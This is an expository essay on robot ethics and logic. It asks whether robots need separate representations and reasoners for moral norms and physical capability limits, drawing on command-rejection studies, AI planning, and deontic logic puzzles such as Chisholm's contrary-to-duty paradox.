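# Moral norms and physical limits in robots: whether they need separate representation and reasoning

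## Two reasons to refuse a command, and what "separate" can mean

A robot that takes orders in ordinary language will sometimes have to refuse one. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this command rejection, and the grounds for it range from a flat battery to the harm that obeying would cause. Briggs and Scheutz (2015) observed in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* that most rejection mechanisms dealt only with a lack of knowledge or ability, because robots could do so little. As robots become more capable, they can do more things that they should not do. Their designers then have to decide whether a robot's internal reasoning should treat "should not" differently from "cannot."

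In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) give a case in which both reasons to refuse apply. Alice has forgotten her computer. She tells Pepper, a humanoid robot, to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his laptop password. Helping her would be wrong, and Pepper's arm motors are also too weak to carry a backpack.

If Pepper says only that it would be wrong to help her break into the laptop, Alice might conclude that it can carry the bag and would have brought it for an innocent errand, and next week she may ask it to carry her own. If Pepper mentions only its motors, she may conclude that a stronger robot would have helped with the break-in. Giving both reasons avoids both mistakes, but it makes the answer longer, against the philosopher Paul Grice's advice that speakers be brief. Hanson and colleagues also worry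 that mentioning the motors makes the moral objection sound less serious. The word "cannot" doesn't separate the two kinds of reason, since English uses it for both. In the videos they later showed participants, the robot began every refusal with "I cannot do that", whether the reason that followed was harm to a person or a likely miss.

A *norm* here is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and one that the agent is able to break. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) point out in *Regulated MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs or robots interact) that a constraint an agent could not violate would be more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Norms need not be moral. The psychologist Bertram Malle, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), writes that norms in a community guide people, make them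 predictable to one another and settle who does which job.

A *capability constraint* is a temporary or permanent limit on what the robot can physically do. Some authors write "capacity" or "feasibility" instead. Briggs and Scheutz ask separately whether the robot can do something now and whether it normally can. Unlike a robot built without arms, one with a broken arm can normally carry trays but can't until it is repaired.

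A command can fall foul of either kind of limit without the other, so there are four cases:

| | The robot may do it | The robot must not do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot can do it** | Carry an empty cup to the kitchen | Tear a plank off the neighbour's fence to mend the floor |
| **The robot cannot do it** | Make a sandwich when the house has no food | Bring Bob's backpack so that Alice can get into his laptop |

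The plank scenario comes from *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), in which a contractor asks for one more plank and a robot takes it from next door. The sandwich example comes from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026).

One might doubt the bottom row, since there seems to be no point in permitting or forbidding something the robot cannot do anyway. *Inability and Permission* (Blumberg, 2024) takes up the same question about people, and rejects both the view that inability always removes permission and the view that it always confers permission. The first view would move the sandwich into the cell with the backpack, so that making lunch in an empty kitchen would count as forbidden. The second would move the backpack into the sandwich's cell. You can neither cure cancer nor commit genocide, yet it sounds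 true that you may cure cancer and false that you may commit genocide. On this account, we assess a permission by considering the situations in which the agent does the thing after all, and asking whether they are at least as good as anything the agent can really bring about. A house in which the robot has somehow made a sandwich passes that test.

Blumberg's case rests partly on how such sentences sound, and many ethical theories hold that an action can be permitted only if the agent can perform it. Keeping the bottom row is also practical for a robot, because people replace motors. If Pepper's only recorded reason for refusing to fetch Bob's backpack is that the backpack is too heavy, that reason no longer applies once someone fits a stronger arm.

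A robot that attempts an action beyond its capability will fail, whereas a forbidden action can succeed and still be wrong, often because its success causes the harm. This difference affects what a user gains by insisting. Slavkovik and colleagues examine ten refusals and ask whether a user should be able to override each one. They answer no for infeasible tasks, where insisting cannot, for example, charge a battery. They answer yes for refusals on legal, ethical or social grounds, as long as the user understands that the robot will break a norm and accepts liability for it. In one of their examples, a passenger who needs to reach a hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. They also answer no when obeying would endanger bystanders, but there the robot is able to obey, and the problem is what would happen if it did.

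### Where the line blurs

Danger to the robot itself is hard to classify. Briggs and Scheutz tested such a case with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, the program for that action checked the sonar sensors, detected no support ahead and marked the goal as failed. The robot replied that it could not walk forward because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order. The robot had now stored the missing support as a belief, and a different chain of rules applied. Under these rules, walking a metre forward might harm the robot, anything that might harm an agent is unsafe, and an agent is permitted not to do what is unsafe. This time the robot objected that walking was unsafe. It walked forward after the person promised to catch it.

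The same fact about the edge led the robot to refuse first in terms of inability and then in terms of permission. Its legs worked throughout, and Briggs and Scheutz describe it as perfectly capable of carrying out the command. By the definitions above, the rule against walking off the edge is a norm. Briggs and colleagues also classify it that way, counting needless damage to the robot among the normative grounds for refusal because teammates and owners have an interest in keeping the machine. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override such a refusal in an emergency, but they then ask whose machine it is to damage. Damage can still become a capability constraint partway through a job, as when a robot ruins its motors on the stairs and can't deliver the sandwich.

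Another difficulty arises when a robot might fail but is not certain to. In the videos that Hanson and colleagues made, the robot puts its chance of failing to push, drop or throw a cup accurately at 10, 50 or 100 percent. Only a 100 percent chance of failure is inability in the strict sense. At 10 percent the robot would usually succeed, so a refusal needs a further reason, such as the harm a failure would do. A one-in-ten chance of spilling soup may be acceptable over kitchen tiles and unacceptable over a baby. Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and the robot is able to act against that standard.

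The same is largely true of a rated load. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) describe a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. In one version, the robot lifts the crate anyway and risks dropping it. In another, it declines and offers to bring a dolly. The rating describes the robot's motors, but if the robot can exceed it, the instruction not to do so is a norm.

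A robot may lack the authority to open a door. If the door is closed but unlocked, the robot can still open it, though doing so would be wrong, whereas if a lock reads the robot's badge and stays shut, the robot cannot get in. The building's owner wants the robot kept out in both cases. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich (2023), in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, note that computer systems generally treat lacking permission as the same as lacking power. For example, a database that denies a user permission to delete a record also makes the deletion impossible. Canon law treats permission and power separately, so a priest who leaves the priesthood loses permission to perform sacraments but keeps the power to perform them.

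Noriega and colleagues use the word *regimentation* for enforcement that makes a violation impossible, as when a bank's software never lets an account go into the red. For a robot, a door locked to enforce a norm is still a capability constraint. Authority can also work without a lock. Briggs and Scheutz reserve certain goals for an administrator. If an ordinary supervisor asks for one of these, the robot has no obligation to comply, however easy the task.

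### How a program represents an action

Designers have to put all this in a form a program can compute with. In AI planning, a *state* is a description of the world at one moment, for example that the robot and the backpack are in the study and the robot's gripper is empty. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before a planner may use it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The action "pick" in Robohub's *Task planning in robotics* requires that the robot and the object be in the same place and that the gripper be empty. Its effects are that the robot holds the object and the gripper is no longer empty.

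Let *s* be the set of facts that hold now. Suppose each precondition of an action *a* requires some fact to be true, and let pre(*a*) be the set of those facts. The planner may use *a* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The action leads to the state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) and add(*a*) are the sets of facts it removes and adds. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the goal holds.

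A designer can account for Pepper's weak motors by adding a precondition to "pick" that the object must weigh less than some limit. The designer can account for Bob's rights in the same way, with a precondition that the object must belong to the person who asks for it. A planner treats both preconditions alike. If either is false, the action is unavailable, and if there is no other way to reach the goal, the planner finds no plan and gives the same output whether the object was too heavy or belonged to someone else.

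The two lines do differ in what happens when they are wrong. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland list the assumptions of classical planning, including a static world, a single actor and no uncertainty. The slides add that most real environments do not meet these assumptions, so predictions go wrong. If the recorded weight of the bag is too low, the arm stalls and someone notices, but if the recorded owner is wrong, the plan can run smoothly to the end.

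Preconditions are *hard constraints*, which a solution may never break. A solution may break a *soft constraint*, but incurs a penalty. Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) measure the quality of a plan by adding up the costs of its actions and the penalties for the soft constraints it breaks. Suppose the short way to the kitchen has a cost of 5 and would wake a sleeping child, while the detour has a cost of 12. If the penalty for waking the child is 10, the short way totals 15 and the robot takes the detour. If the penalty is 4, the short way totals 9 and the robot takes it, waking the child. Designers can make norms hard constraints too, rather than reserving those for limits on capability. For example, they may want to rule out any plan in which the robot scalds a guest, however high the cost of the alternatives.

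Some planners give the whole problem to a *solver*, a general-purpose program that takes a list of constraints on unknown quantities and looks for values that satisfy them all. The lecture notes *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describe a way to translate planning problems into this form.

Robots that learn by trial and error work from a *reward*, a number that they receive after each step, and training favours behaviour that brings a higher total. Kuzmenko and Shvai train simulated robots on a reward that begins

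*R* = *w*<sub>task</sub> × progress − *w*<sub>safety</sub> × violation − *w*<sub>blame</sub> × blame

and continues with terms for trust and for the manner of refusing. Each *w* is a weight. They set the weight on safety above the weight on the task, and both above the social weights. "Violation" here means that the robot complied with a risky command and a safety breach followed. A safety breach and a supervisor's blame thus enter the same sum as two subtractions. Kuzmenko and Shvai also test a version with an *action mask*, which removes "comply" from the robot's options when the risk is high. The penalty is a soft constraint and the mask a hard one. For the masked robot, a command it should not obey has become one it cannot obey.

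### Three kinds of separation

A designer can separate norms from physical limits to different degrees. The weakest is *separate labels*. The designer leaves both preconditions of "pick" in place and tags the one about ownership as a norm and the one about weight as a capability constraint. Everything else is shared, so the robot plans as before. When it has to refuse, a program can trace which precondition was not met and word the refusal to match.

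With *separate representations*, the two kinds of knowledge are written in different languages or kept in different stores. The weight limit stays in the description of the action. The rule about other people's property goes into a list of norms, which uses terms for obligation and permission that the action descriptions don't have. One program may still read both and produce a single plan.

The strongest form of separation is *separate reasoners*, in which different procedures or components draw the conclusions about moral norms and physical limits. One component might plan how to fetch the backpack with no information about who owns it, and another might then inspect the plan and reject it.

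Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A result from planning research, though unrelated to morality, illustrates this. A soft goal is one that adds value to a plan if achieved but that the plan may leave out. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) showed that an ordinary planner can handle such goals, even though it must choose which of them to pursue as well as find a low-cost way to reach them. Researchers had previously built special planners for this. The method adds an artificial hard goal for each soft goal. At the end of the plan, the planner can reach this hard goal by a zero-cost action if the soft goal holds, or otherwise by an action whose cost equals the soft goal's value. The lowest-cost plan for the new problem is then the best plan for the original one.

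Ordinary planners did better on the translated versions of problems from a planning competition than the special planners did on the originals. Keyder and Geffner found that a similar translation works for penalties on conditions to avoid, which have roughly the form of a very simple norm. The distinction between hard and soft goals is real and useful in these problems, but it gives no reason to build a second reasoner.

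Briggs and colleagues hold that a robot must represent its ethical principles explicitly, because one that has only learned to act well from examples cannot cite a principle to justify a refusal. This is a good reason to write the norms down, but it leaves open whether they should be stored separately, since a precondition labeled as a norm is also explicit. Hanson and colleagues go further, suggesting that "different knowledge representation and reasoning mechanisms may be needed" for norms and for feasibility. Their proposal covers both separate representations and separate reasoners.

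## What norms need that physical limits do not: violation, repair and exceptions

*Deontic logic* studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the comparison between obligation and necessity goes back at least to tenth-century Islamic thought, and the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it the basis of this new branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Because logicians modelled deontic logic on the logic of necessity and possibility, the places where the analogy fails help show what norms need that physical limits don't.

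### Obligation as a kind of necessity

The formula □*p* means "it is physically necessary that *p*", O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*", and ¬ means "not". *p* is physically possible when its negation is not necessary (¬□¬*p*). Similarly, *p* is permitted when its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬*p*), and forbidden when its negation is obligatory (O¬*p*).

*Standard deontic logic*, the most studied system, adds two axioms to ordinary logic (the arrow means "if … then"):

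K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)

D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*

If it ought to be that the robot uses both hands if it carries the tray, and it ought to carry the tray, then by axiom K it ought to use both hands. Under axiom D, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Another rule makes whatever logic alone can prove obligatory, and logicians keep it mostly for convenience.

The operator O is defined using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might be. A world *v* is acceptable from a world *w* if everything obligatory in *w* is true in *v*. O*p* is true in *w* when *p* is true in every world acceptable from *w*. D holds because the logic requires at least one acceptable world for every *w*. If *p* and ¬*p* were both obligatory in *w*, both would have to be true in that acceptable world, which is impossible.

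Physical necessity works the same way, with physically possible worlds in place of acceptable ones. But the actual world is always physically possible, so if *p* holds in every physically possible world, it also holds in the actual one. This makes □*p* → *p* an axiom, known as T. The deontic counterpart, O*p* → *p*, is false because people and robots do things they ought not to do, so the actual world need not be an acceptable one.

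If a robot's program includes the statement that its arm cannot lift three kilograms, and its sensors show the arm holding a three-kilogram bag, at least one of the two must be wrong. But if the program includes the norm that the robot must not spill coffee, and its camera shows coffee on the floor, both the norm and the camera image may be correct.

Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum make the same point about a personnel database in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*. An employee's age never decreases, and suppose that their salary never should either. A falling age in the database must be a data-entry error, but a falling salary may be an accurate record of the employer breaking the rule. The database therefore has to be able to store the pay cut and mark it as a violation. Meyer and colleagues call the salary rule a soft constraint, meaning that the system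 must be able to represent a breach of it, whereas in planning the term means that a breach carries a penalty.

### Coffee on the floor

Once a robot has recorded a violation, it needs to know what to do next. A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is one that applies only when another has been broken. Among the examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* are apologising to a friend you have hurt and paying a fine on an overdue library book. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how hard such obligations are to write down in standard deontic logic. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Here is a version for a robot:

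1. The robot ought not to spill coffee.
2. It ought to be that if the robot doesn't spill coffee, it doesn't mop (a wet floor is slippery).
3. If the robot spills coffee, it ought to mop.
4. The robot spills coffee.

Nobody has trouble understanding this. The four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A translation into logic ought to preserve both properties. Let *s* stand for "the robot spills coffee" and *m* for "the robot mops". The "if" in sentences 2 and 3 can go either inside or outside the scope of O, which gives three translations worth trying:

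| Sentence | Follow the English wording | Put both "ifs" inside O | Put both "ifs" outside O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬*s* | O¬*s* | O¬*s* |
| 2 | O(¬*s* → ¬*m*) | O(¬*s* → ¬*m*) | ¬*s* → O¬*m* |
| 3 | *s* → O*m* | O(*s* → *m*) | *s* → O*m* |
| 4 | *s* | *s* | *s* |
| **Result** | Contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

The translation that follows the English wording leads to a contradiction. By axiom K, O(¬*s* → ¬*m*) gives O¬*s* → O¬*m*. Since O¬*s* is true, O¬*m* is too, so the robot ought not to mop. But *s* is also true, and together with *s* → O*m* it gives O*m*, so the robot ought to mop. Under axiom D, O*m* and O¬*m* cannot both be true.

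Putting both "ifs" inside O removes the contradiction, but the rule about mopping then follows trivially from the rule against spilling and no longer requires the robot to mop after a spill. In this logic, "if *s* then *m*" is false only when *s* is true and *m* is false. The robot spills nothing in any acceptable world, so "if it spills, it mops" is true in all of them, whether or not mopping is required. "If it spills, it sets fire to the kitchen" is true in all of them for the same reason.

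With both "ifs" outside, the problem is in sentence 2 instead. The robot did spill, so any sentence beginning "if the robot doesn't spill" is automatically true.

The redundancy in that last result seems to me to matter little in practice, because a robot's rulebook contains the first three sentences permanently, while the spill is a passing fact, and the rule against needless mopping applies on days without a spill. But there is a further problem on the day of the spill. The logic gives both O¬*s* and O*m*, and combines them into O(¬*s* ∧ *m*), where ∧ means "and", meaning that the robot ought not to have spilled any coffee and ought to mop it up. Logicians call this the *pragmatic oddity*, and no plan can satisfy the combined obligation once the coffee is on the floor.

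Dropping D doesn't help much either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the wording-based translation would still make mopping both obligatory and forbidden, which the English sentences don't imply. It would also make everything else obligatory. No world contains both mopping and no mopping, so there would be no acceptable worlds, and any statement would be vacuously true in all of them.

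Deontic logic has other paradoxes, but a designer can live with most of them. In Ross's paradox, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. A robot that burns the letter still violates the original obligation to mail it. Meyer and colleagues argue that all the paradoxes are harmless in computer systems except those about contrary-to-duty obligations, which come up constantly. Their version of Chisholm's puzzle is an ordinary engineering case: there should be no error; if there is an error, there should be a warning; if there is no error, there should be no warning; and there is an error.

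### Obligations with a condition built in

The usual response is to give conditional obligations their own operator instead of building them from O and an ordinary "if". In *dyadic* deontic logic, this operator takes two sentences, and O(*q* | *p*) means that, given *p*, it ought to be that *q*. One early account ranks worlds from better to worse and treats O(*q* | *p*) as true when *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. A plain obligation O*q* is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds overall.

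In the coffee example, four kinds of world can be ranked from best to worst: no spill and no mopping, no spill but needless mopping, a spill that the robot mops up, and a spill that it leaves. The best worlds overall contain no spill. The best worlds without a spill contain no mopping, and the best worlds with a spill contain mopping. All four of Chisholm's sentences can therefore be true together. They are also independent. For example, swapping the last two kinds of world removes the obligation to mop after a spill but leaves the other sentences true. Nothing follows about setting fire to the kitchen.

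However, the best worlds overall contain no mopping, so the plain obligation is still O¬*m*, even with coffee on the floor. A robot that acted on plain obligations would leave the spill there. To derive an instruction to mop from O(*m* | *s*), the robot needs a rule for dropping the condition.

Two such rules look reasonable. Under *factual detachment*, if *p* is true and O(*q* | *p*), then O*q*. Under *deontic detachment*, if *p* is obligatory and O(*q* | *p*), then O*q*. Accepting both without restriction brings the contradiction back, because the spill yields an obligation to mop and the obligation not to spill yields an obligation not to mop.

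Factual detachment also goes wrong by itself. In a much-discussed case from Forrester (1984), someone is going to commit a murder, and if one murders, one ought to do it gently. Unrestricted factual detachment gives this person an obligation to murder gently, although they could still refrain from murdering anyone. A common repair is to let the condition drop only when it is settled:

(□*p* ∧ O(*q* | *p*)) → O*q*

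Here □*p* can mean that *p* is settled, in the sense that it is now physically impossible to change. While the cup is still tilting, the spill isn't settled, and the robot should level the cup. Once the coffee reaches the floor, the spill is settled, and the robot should mop it up.

I find this the most telling detail in the debate about Chisholm's puzzle because it is evidence against the strongest form of separation. The box in that formula stands for physical knowledge. A component that held all the robot's norms but had no information about what the robot could still change could not determine which obligation was in force.

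Carmo and Jones (2002) proposed a more elaborate solution that distinguishes ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the robot ought neither to spill nor to mop, but actually it ought to mop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. Carmo and Jones treat whatever follows from the agent's decisions as fixed when they work out its actual obligations. A robot that had merely decided to tip the cup would then have an actual obligation to fetch the mop, and none to hold the cup level. So a robot needs more than a rule to act on its actual obligations and keep the ideal ones as a record of what went wrong.

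### When nothing can go wrong on paper

Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, used the library regulations at Imperial College to argue that designers need some form of deontic logic as soon as they have to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. Conversely, a designer who makes every norm unbreakable does not need that distinction, but loses the means to describe a breach.

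Regimentation makes a rule impossible to break, whereas under regulation agents can break the rule and have to choose not to. Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with first drawing this distinction, in work on computer systems. A designer who regiments the rule against spilling removes every possible world with a spill from the robot's model. In the worlds that remain, "no spill" is both obligatory and necessary, and a rule about mopping after a spill never applies.

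A library program described by Meyer and colleagues shows what is lost when a system cannot represent violations. When someone borrows a book, the program creates an obligation to return it within three weeks. If the borrower fails to do so, the program records that this particular obligation has been violated, and that record creates an obligation to pay two dollars. If the program could represent only states in which books come back on time, it could not record the violation or impose the fine, even though the book would still be missing.

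A robot differs from a library in that its designer can make it obey, but the designer controls only the robot's choices. Noriega and colleagues observe that even a bank whose software blocks overdrafts cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Likewise, a designer can remove "walk fast with a full cup" from a robot's options but cannot stop a child from running into its arm.

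Once there is coffee on the floor, what the planner does depends on how the designer wrote the rule. If the rule is a hard constraint that no state in a plan may have coffee on the floor, every plan now begins in a state that breaks it, so the planner can't find a plan for anything, even mopping. If the rule is instead a precondition on carrying a cup, the planner can go on working, but the precondition doesn't make it plan to mop.

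The example of the child also shows a distinction that Meyer and colleagues think is important enough to need two different logics. "The floor ought to be dry" is about the state of the world, while "the robot ought not to spill" is about what the robot does. When a child knocks the cup over, the floor is not as it ought to be, although the robot may have done nothing wrong. The robot should still mop the floor, but it doesn't need to apologise.

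Regimentation can still be a reasonable choice. It is simpler than detecting violations and responding to them, and it suits serious norms, such as the one against scalding a guest. But it makes a robot less flexible. A taxi whose software rules out illegal U-turns cannot make one even when a passenger has to get to a hospital.

### Exceptions

An agent can depart from a norm without violating it if the norm has an exception. Standard deontic logic handles exceptions badly because many arise from conflicts between obligations, which its axiom D rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has agreed to meet you for lunch but whose child starts to choke. Everyone agrees that the obligation to help the child overrides the obligation to meet you, but the logic has no weights or priorities to represent this.

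Defeasible deontic logic does. A *defeasible rule* holds by default and gives way to exceptions or stronger rules. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses this logic to check the choices of a learning agent. A strict rule, written →, always holds. A defeasible rule is written ⇒. A subscript O marks a rule whose conclusion is an obligation, and a subscript C marks a rule about what counts as what. A small theory for the coffee robot might look like this:

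- Facts: there is a spill, and a baby is asleep in the room.
- c1: baby asleep →<sub>C</sub> quiet time
- r1: spill ⇒<sub>O</sub> mop
- r2: quiet time ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬mop
- Priority: r2 > r1

The theorem prover, SPINdle, first derives from c1 that it is quiet time. Rules r1 and r2 now both apply but give opposite results. Because r2 has priority, SPINdle concludes that the robot ought not to mop. Without that priority, it would conclude neither that the robot ought to mop nor that it ought not to.

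The designer can add a further exception without rewriting the old rules. If the coffee is on the stairs, someone may fall:

- r3: spill on stairs ⇒<sub>O</sub> mop
- Priority: r3 > r2

Now the robot ought to mop regardless of the baby. A weaker kind of rule, called a *defeater*, can block a conclusion but never establish one. If Alice says that the robot may leave the mess, a defeater cancels the obligation to mop without forbidding mopping, which distinguishes "you needn't" from "you mustn't".

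A robot that departs from a norm under an exception does not violate it. While the baby sleeps, r2 defeats r1, so a robot that leaves the coffee where it is has broken no norm. A robot that spills the coffee violates the norm against spilling, which has no exception, and mopping up afterwards doesn't undo the violation.

Rule c1 is a *constitutive norm*, one of the form "X counts as Y" in some context. It connects what the robot's sensors can detect, such as a sleeping baby, with the more abstract terms in which people write norms, but doesn't itself tell the robot what to do. In Neufeld's example from traffic law, drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To treat the permission as an exception to the prohibition, a program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "safe", perhaps that moving within a metre of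 another object counts as unsafe. Noriega and colleagues describe how constitutive norms also create facts. For example, handing over goods for money counts as a sale only if the seller owns them.

Exceptions by themselves, however, do not require a special logic. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated a rule for a care-home robot into ordinary propositional logic. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* stand for an obligation to open the curtains, *n* for an obligation not to, and *s* for an obligation to explain. The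 rule becomes

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

Each exception is now an extra condition, and any standard logic program can do the remaining reasoning. Troquard and colleagues accept that specialised logics are valuable for more complex norms, but they consider ordinary tools enough for rules of this pattern.

The translation separates norms from facts only by using different variables for them. The letter *o* means "there is an obligation to open the curtains" and has no logical connection with the curtains being open. If the rail jams, *o* stays true, the curtains stay shut, and no contradiction arises. This is a very simple way to avoid inferring "true" from "obligatory", but the modeller has to write in everything the program needs about obligations, including that *o* and *n* conflict.

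### Physical knowledge has exceptions too

Like moral norms, a robot's knowledge of its own abilities is full of exceptions. Pepper can't lift the backpack unless someone takes the books out. A Nao can normally walk forward, but not when its leg is broken. A designer could write these as defeasible rules with priorities, and SPINdle would handle them, since it draws conclusions about facts as well as obligations.

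Recovery isn't special to norms either. The rule "if the cup slips, grip it again" has the same form as "if you spill, mop". Meyer and colleagues report that some database researchers treat every constraint on the data, moral or not, as something that ought to hold, so that a program can specify what to do when one fails.

I think this objection defeats the claim that exceptions or recovery plans set norms apart from physical limits, but not the claim that violability does. If Pepper's arm keeps lifting bags that it supposedly can't lift, the recorded limit is wrong and someone should correct it. A defeasible limit can survive a few surprises, but enough of them will overturn it. But spilling coffee every morning for a year is no evidence that spilling is allowed. A robot that revised its norms the way it revises its estimate of its own strength would conclude from its failures that they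 were acceptable. Conventions sometimes lapse when everybody ignores them, but then the community has changed the rule, which one robot can't do alone.

Recovery and repair also differ when the task ends. If Alice decides that she doesn't want coffee, the robot no longer has a reason to pick up the cup and refill it, but it should still mop the floor. An ordinary planner would mop if a clean floor were another of its goals, but that goal isn't enough to determine when the robot should apologise. Suppose there are two identical puddles, one that the robot spilled and one from a leaking roof. The robot should mop up both but apologise only for the one it spilled. To get this right, the planner needs a record of who caused each puddle and a rule linking that record to an apology, and a designer who adds these has built a representation of violation by hand.

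Conflicts between norms also differ from conflicts between physical limits. If two rules conflict about whether Pepper can lift a certain bag, at least one is wrong, and Pepper can find out by trying. The norm about sleeping babies and the norm about spills can both be correct and still conflict. Testing the robot's motors won't show which norm takes priority, so someone with the authority to decide has to set the order.

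Tagging a precondition as a norm is not enough to handle violation, repair and exceptions, because a precondition applies before an action and violations have consequences afterwards. But this doesn't require a second reasoner. In Neufeld's work, the reasoner SPINdle takes the facts, the "counts as" rules and the obligations as a single theory and returns factual and deontic conclusions together, in time proportional to the size of the theory.

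## Whether one logic can hold both

SPINdle draws factual and deontic conclusions from one theory, but it has special rules for obligations. In the 1950s the logician Alan Ross Anderson found a way to derive what is obligatory through ordinary reasoning about what is possible, by adding a single symbol. His method makes a stronger case against separate reasoners than SPINdle does.

### Obligation as avoiding a violation

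Let *v* mean "a violation has occurred". Anderson's definition is

O*p* = □(¬*p* → *v*)

In words, *p* is obligatory when it is necessary that if *p* is false, a violation has occurred. If the box stands for physical necessity, "the robot ought not to spill coffee" means that every physically possible world with a spill contains a violation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stig Kanger gave an equivalent definition at about the same time, and Leibniz already had the idea.

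Anderson adds one assumption, that a violation is avoidable (¬□*v*), meaning that at least one possible world has none. Both axioms of standard deontic logic then follow from the ordinary logic of necessity.

For axiom K, suppose that O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* are true, and take any possible world without a violation. Both *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are true there, because every possible world where either is false contains a violation. So *q* is true there too. Every possible world where *q* is false therefore contains a violation, which is what O*q* means.

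To prove axiom D, suppose that *p* and ¬*p* are both obligatory. Then every possible world where *p* is false contains a violation, and so does every possible world where *p* is true. Every possible world therefore contains a violation, which contradicts the assumption that violations are avoidable.

The definition may be circular as an analysis of obligation, since "violation" seems to mean failing to do something obligatory. A robot's designer can ignore this worry, but still has to specify which worlds contain violations, and a description of motors and cups doesn't include that information. Anderson removed the need for a special operator by putting the norms in *v*.

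A more practical problem is that □*p* → O*p* is a theorem, so whatever is physically necessary is obligatory and whatever is physically impossible is forbidden. If the house has no food, no possible world contains a sandwich, so every possible world with a sandwich trivially contains a violation. Making lunch is therefore forbidden, which is the view of inability that Blumberg rejects. A robot that explained its refusals by this formula would cite a norm whenever it was merely unable to do something. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) studies a 1967 version in which Anderson used a stricter "if" that requires a connection between its two halves, which the absence of sandwiches doesn't establish.

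### One marker or several

Anderson's formula is about states of affairs, whereas a planner chooses actions. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on a system he published in 1988 that applies the same idea to actions. The formula [*a*]*p* means that *p* holds after the agent performs action *a*. An action is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation state:

F*a* = [*a*]*v*

Meyer defines permission and obligation from this in the usual way. The formula suits a planner well because, if the planner can already predict the state that follows "walk fast with a full cup", it only has to check whether *v* holds there.

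When an action has several possible outcomes, a logic of norms needs a rule for how many of them must be bad before the action is forbidden. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* compares a rule that forbids an action only if every way of carrying it out leads to a violation with one that forbids it if at least one way does, and finds that both have implausible theorems. If a robot has a one-in-ten chance of spilling soup, the first rule lets it carry the soup over a baby, because it might not spill, while the second forbids the attempt even if the soup could only land on kitchen tiles.

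A single marker also causes problems after a violation. While coffee is on the floor, *v* is true, so any action that leaves it there, even answering the door, leads to a violation state and counts as forbidden. If *v* instead records that the spill happened, which mopping can't undo, then *v* is true in every world the robot can still reach. By Anderson's definition, everything is then obligatory, including arson as well as mopping.

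Meyer's remedy is to give each norm its own marker. One marker can record that the robot spilled coffee, and another that it left a puddle. The first stays true whatever the robot does next, but the robot can still avoid the second by mopping. Meyer reports that with several markers the system can represent Chisholm's puzzle whether the second duty falls before, during or after the first.

In work with Dignum and Wieringa, Meyer also compared the state before an action with the state after it. The examples here concern the puddle marker:

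| Before | After | Status of the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | Violation | Undesirable | Spill coffee and drive on |
| No violation | No violation | Indifferent | Carry the cup level |
| Violation | Violation | Indifferent | Answer the door, leaving the puddle |
| Violation | No violation | Desirable | Mop |

Marking only states still misses violations committed along the way. Van der Meyden pointed out that in Meyer's original system, killing the president and then doing something harmless could count as permitted, because only the final state mattered. The same system could also permit a robot to cut through someone's bedroom on its way to the kitchen. Later systems therefore mark steps as well as states. In one by Sergot and Craven, permitted states and steps are green and the others red, and any step from a green state to a red one must be red.

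When norms conflict, every option may carry a violation marker. Separate markers show which norm each option would break, but the robot also needs a way to tell which violation is worse. If the designer ranks scalding a guest as worse than spilling coffee, the program can choose the option with the less serious violation. To do this, it checks whether any available alternative is better, rather than whether an option is free of violations.

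### One procedure for "can" and "must"

Linguists use the same kind of comparison to explain ordinary words. *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (Kratzer 1977) argues that the many uses of these two words share a single relative notion of possibility and necessity. On this account, "must" means the same thing in "I must sneeze" and "visitors must leave by six", but relative to different information.

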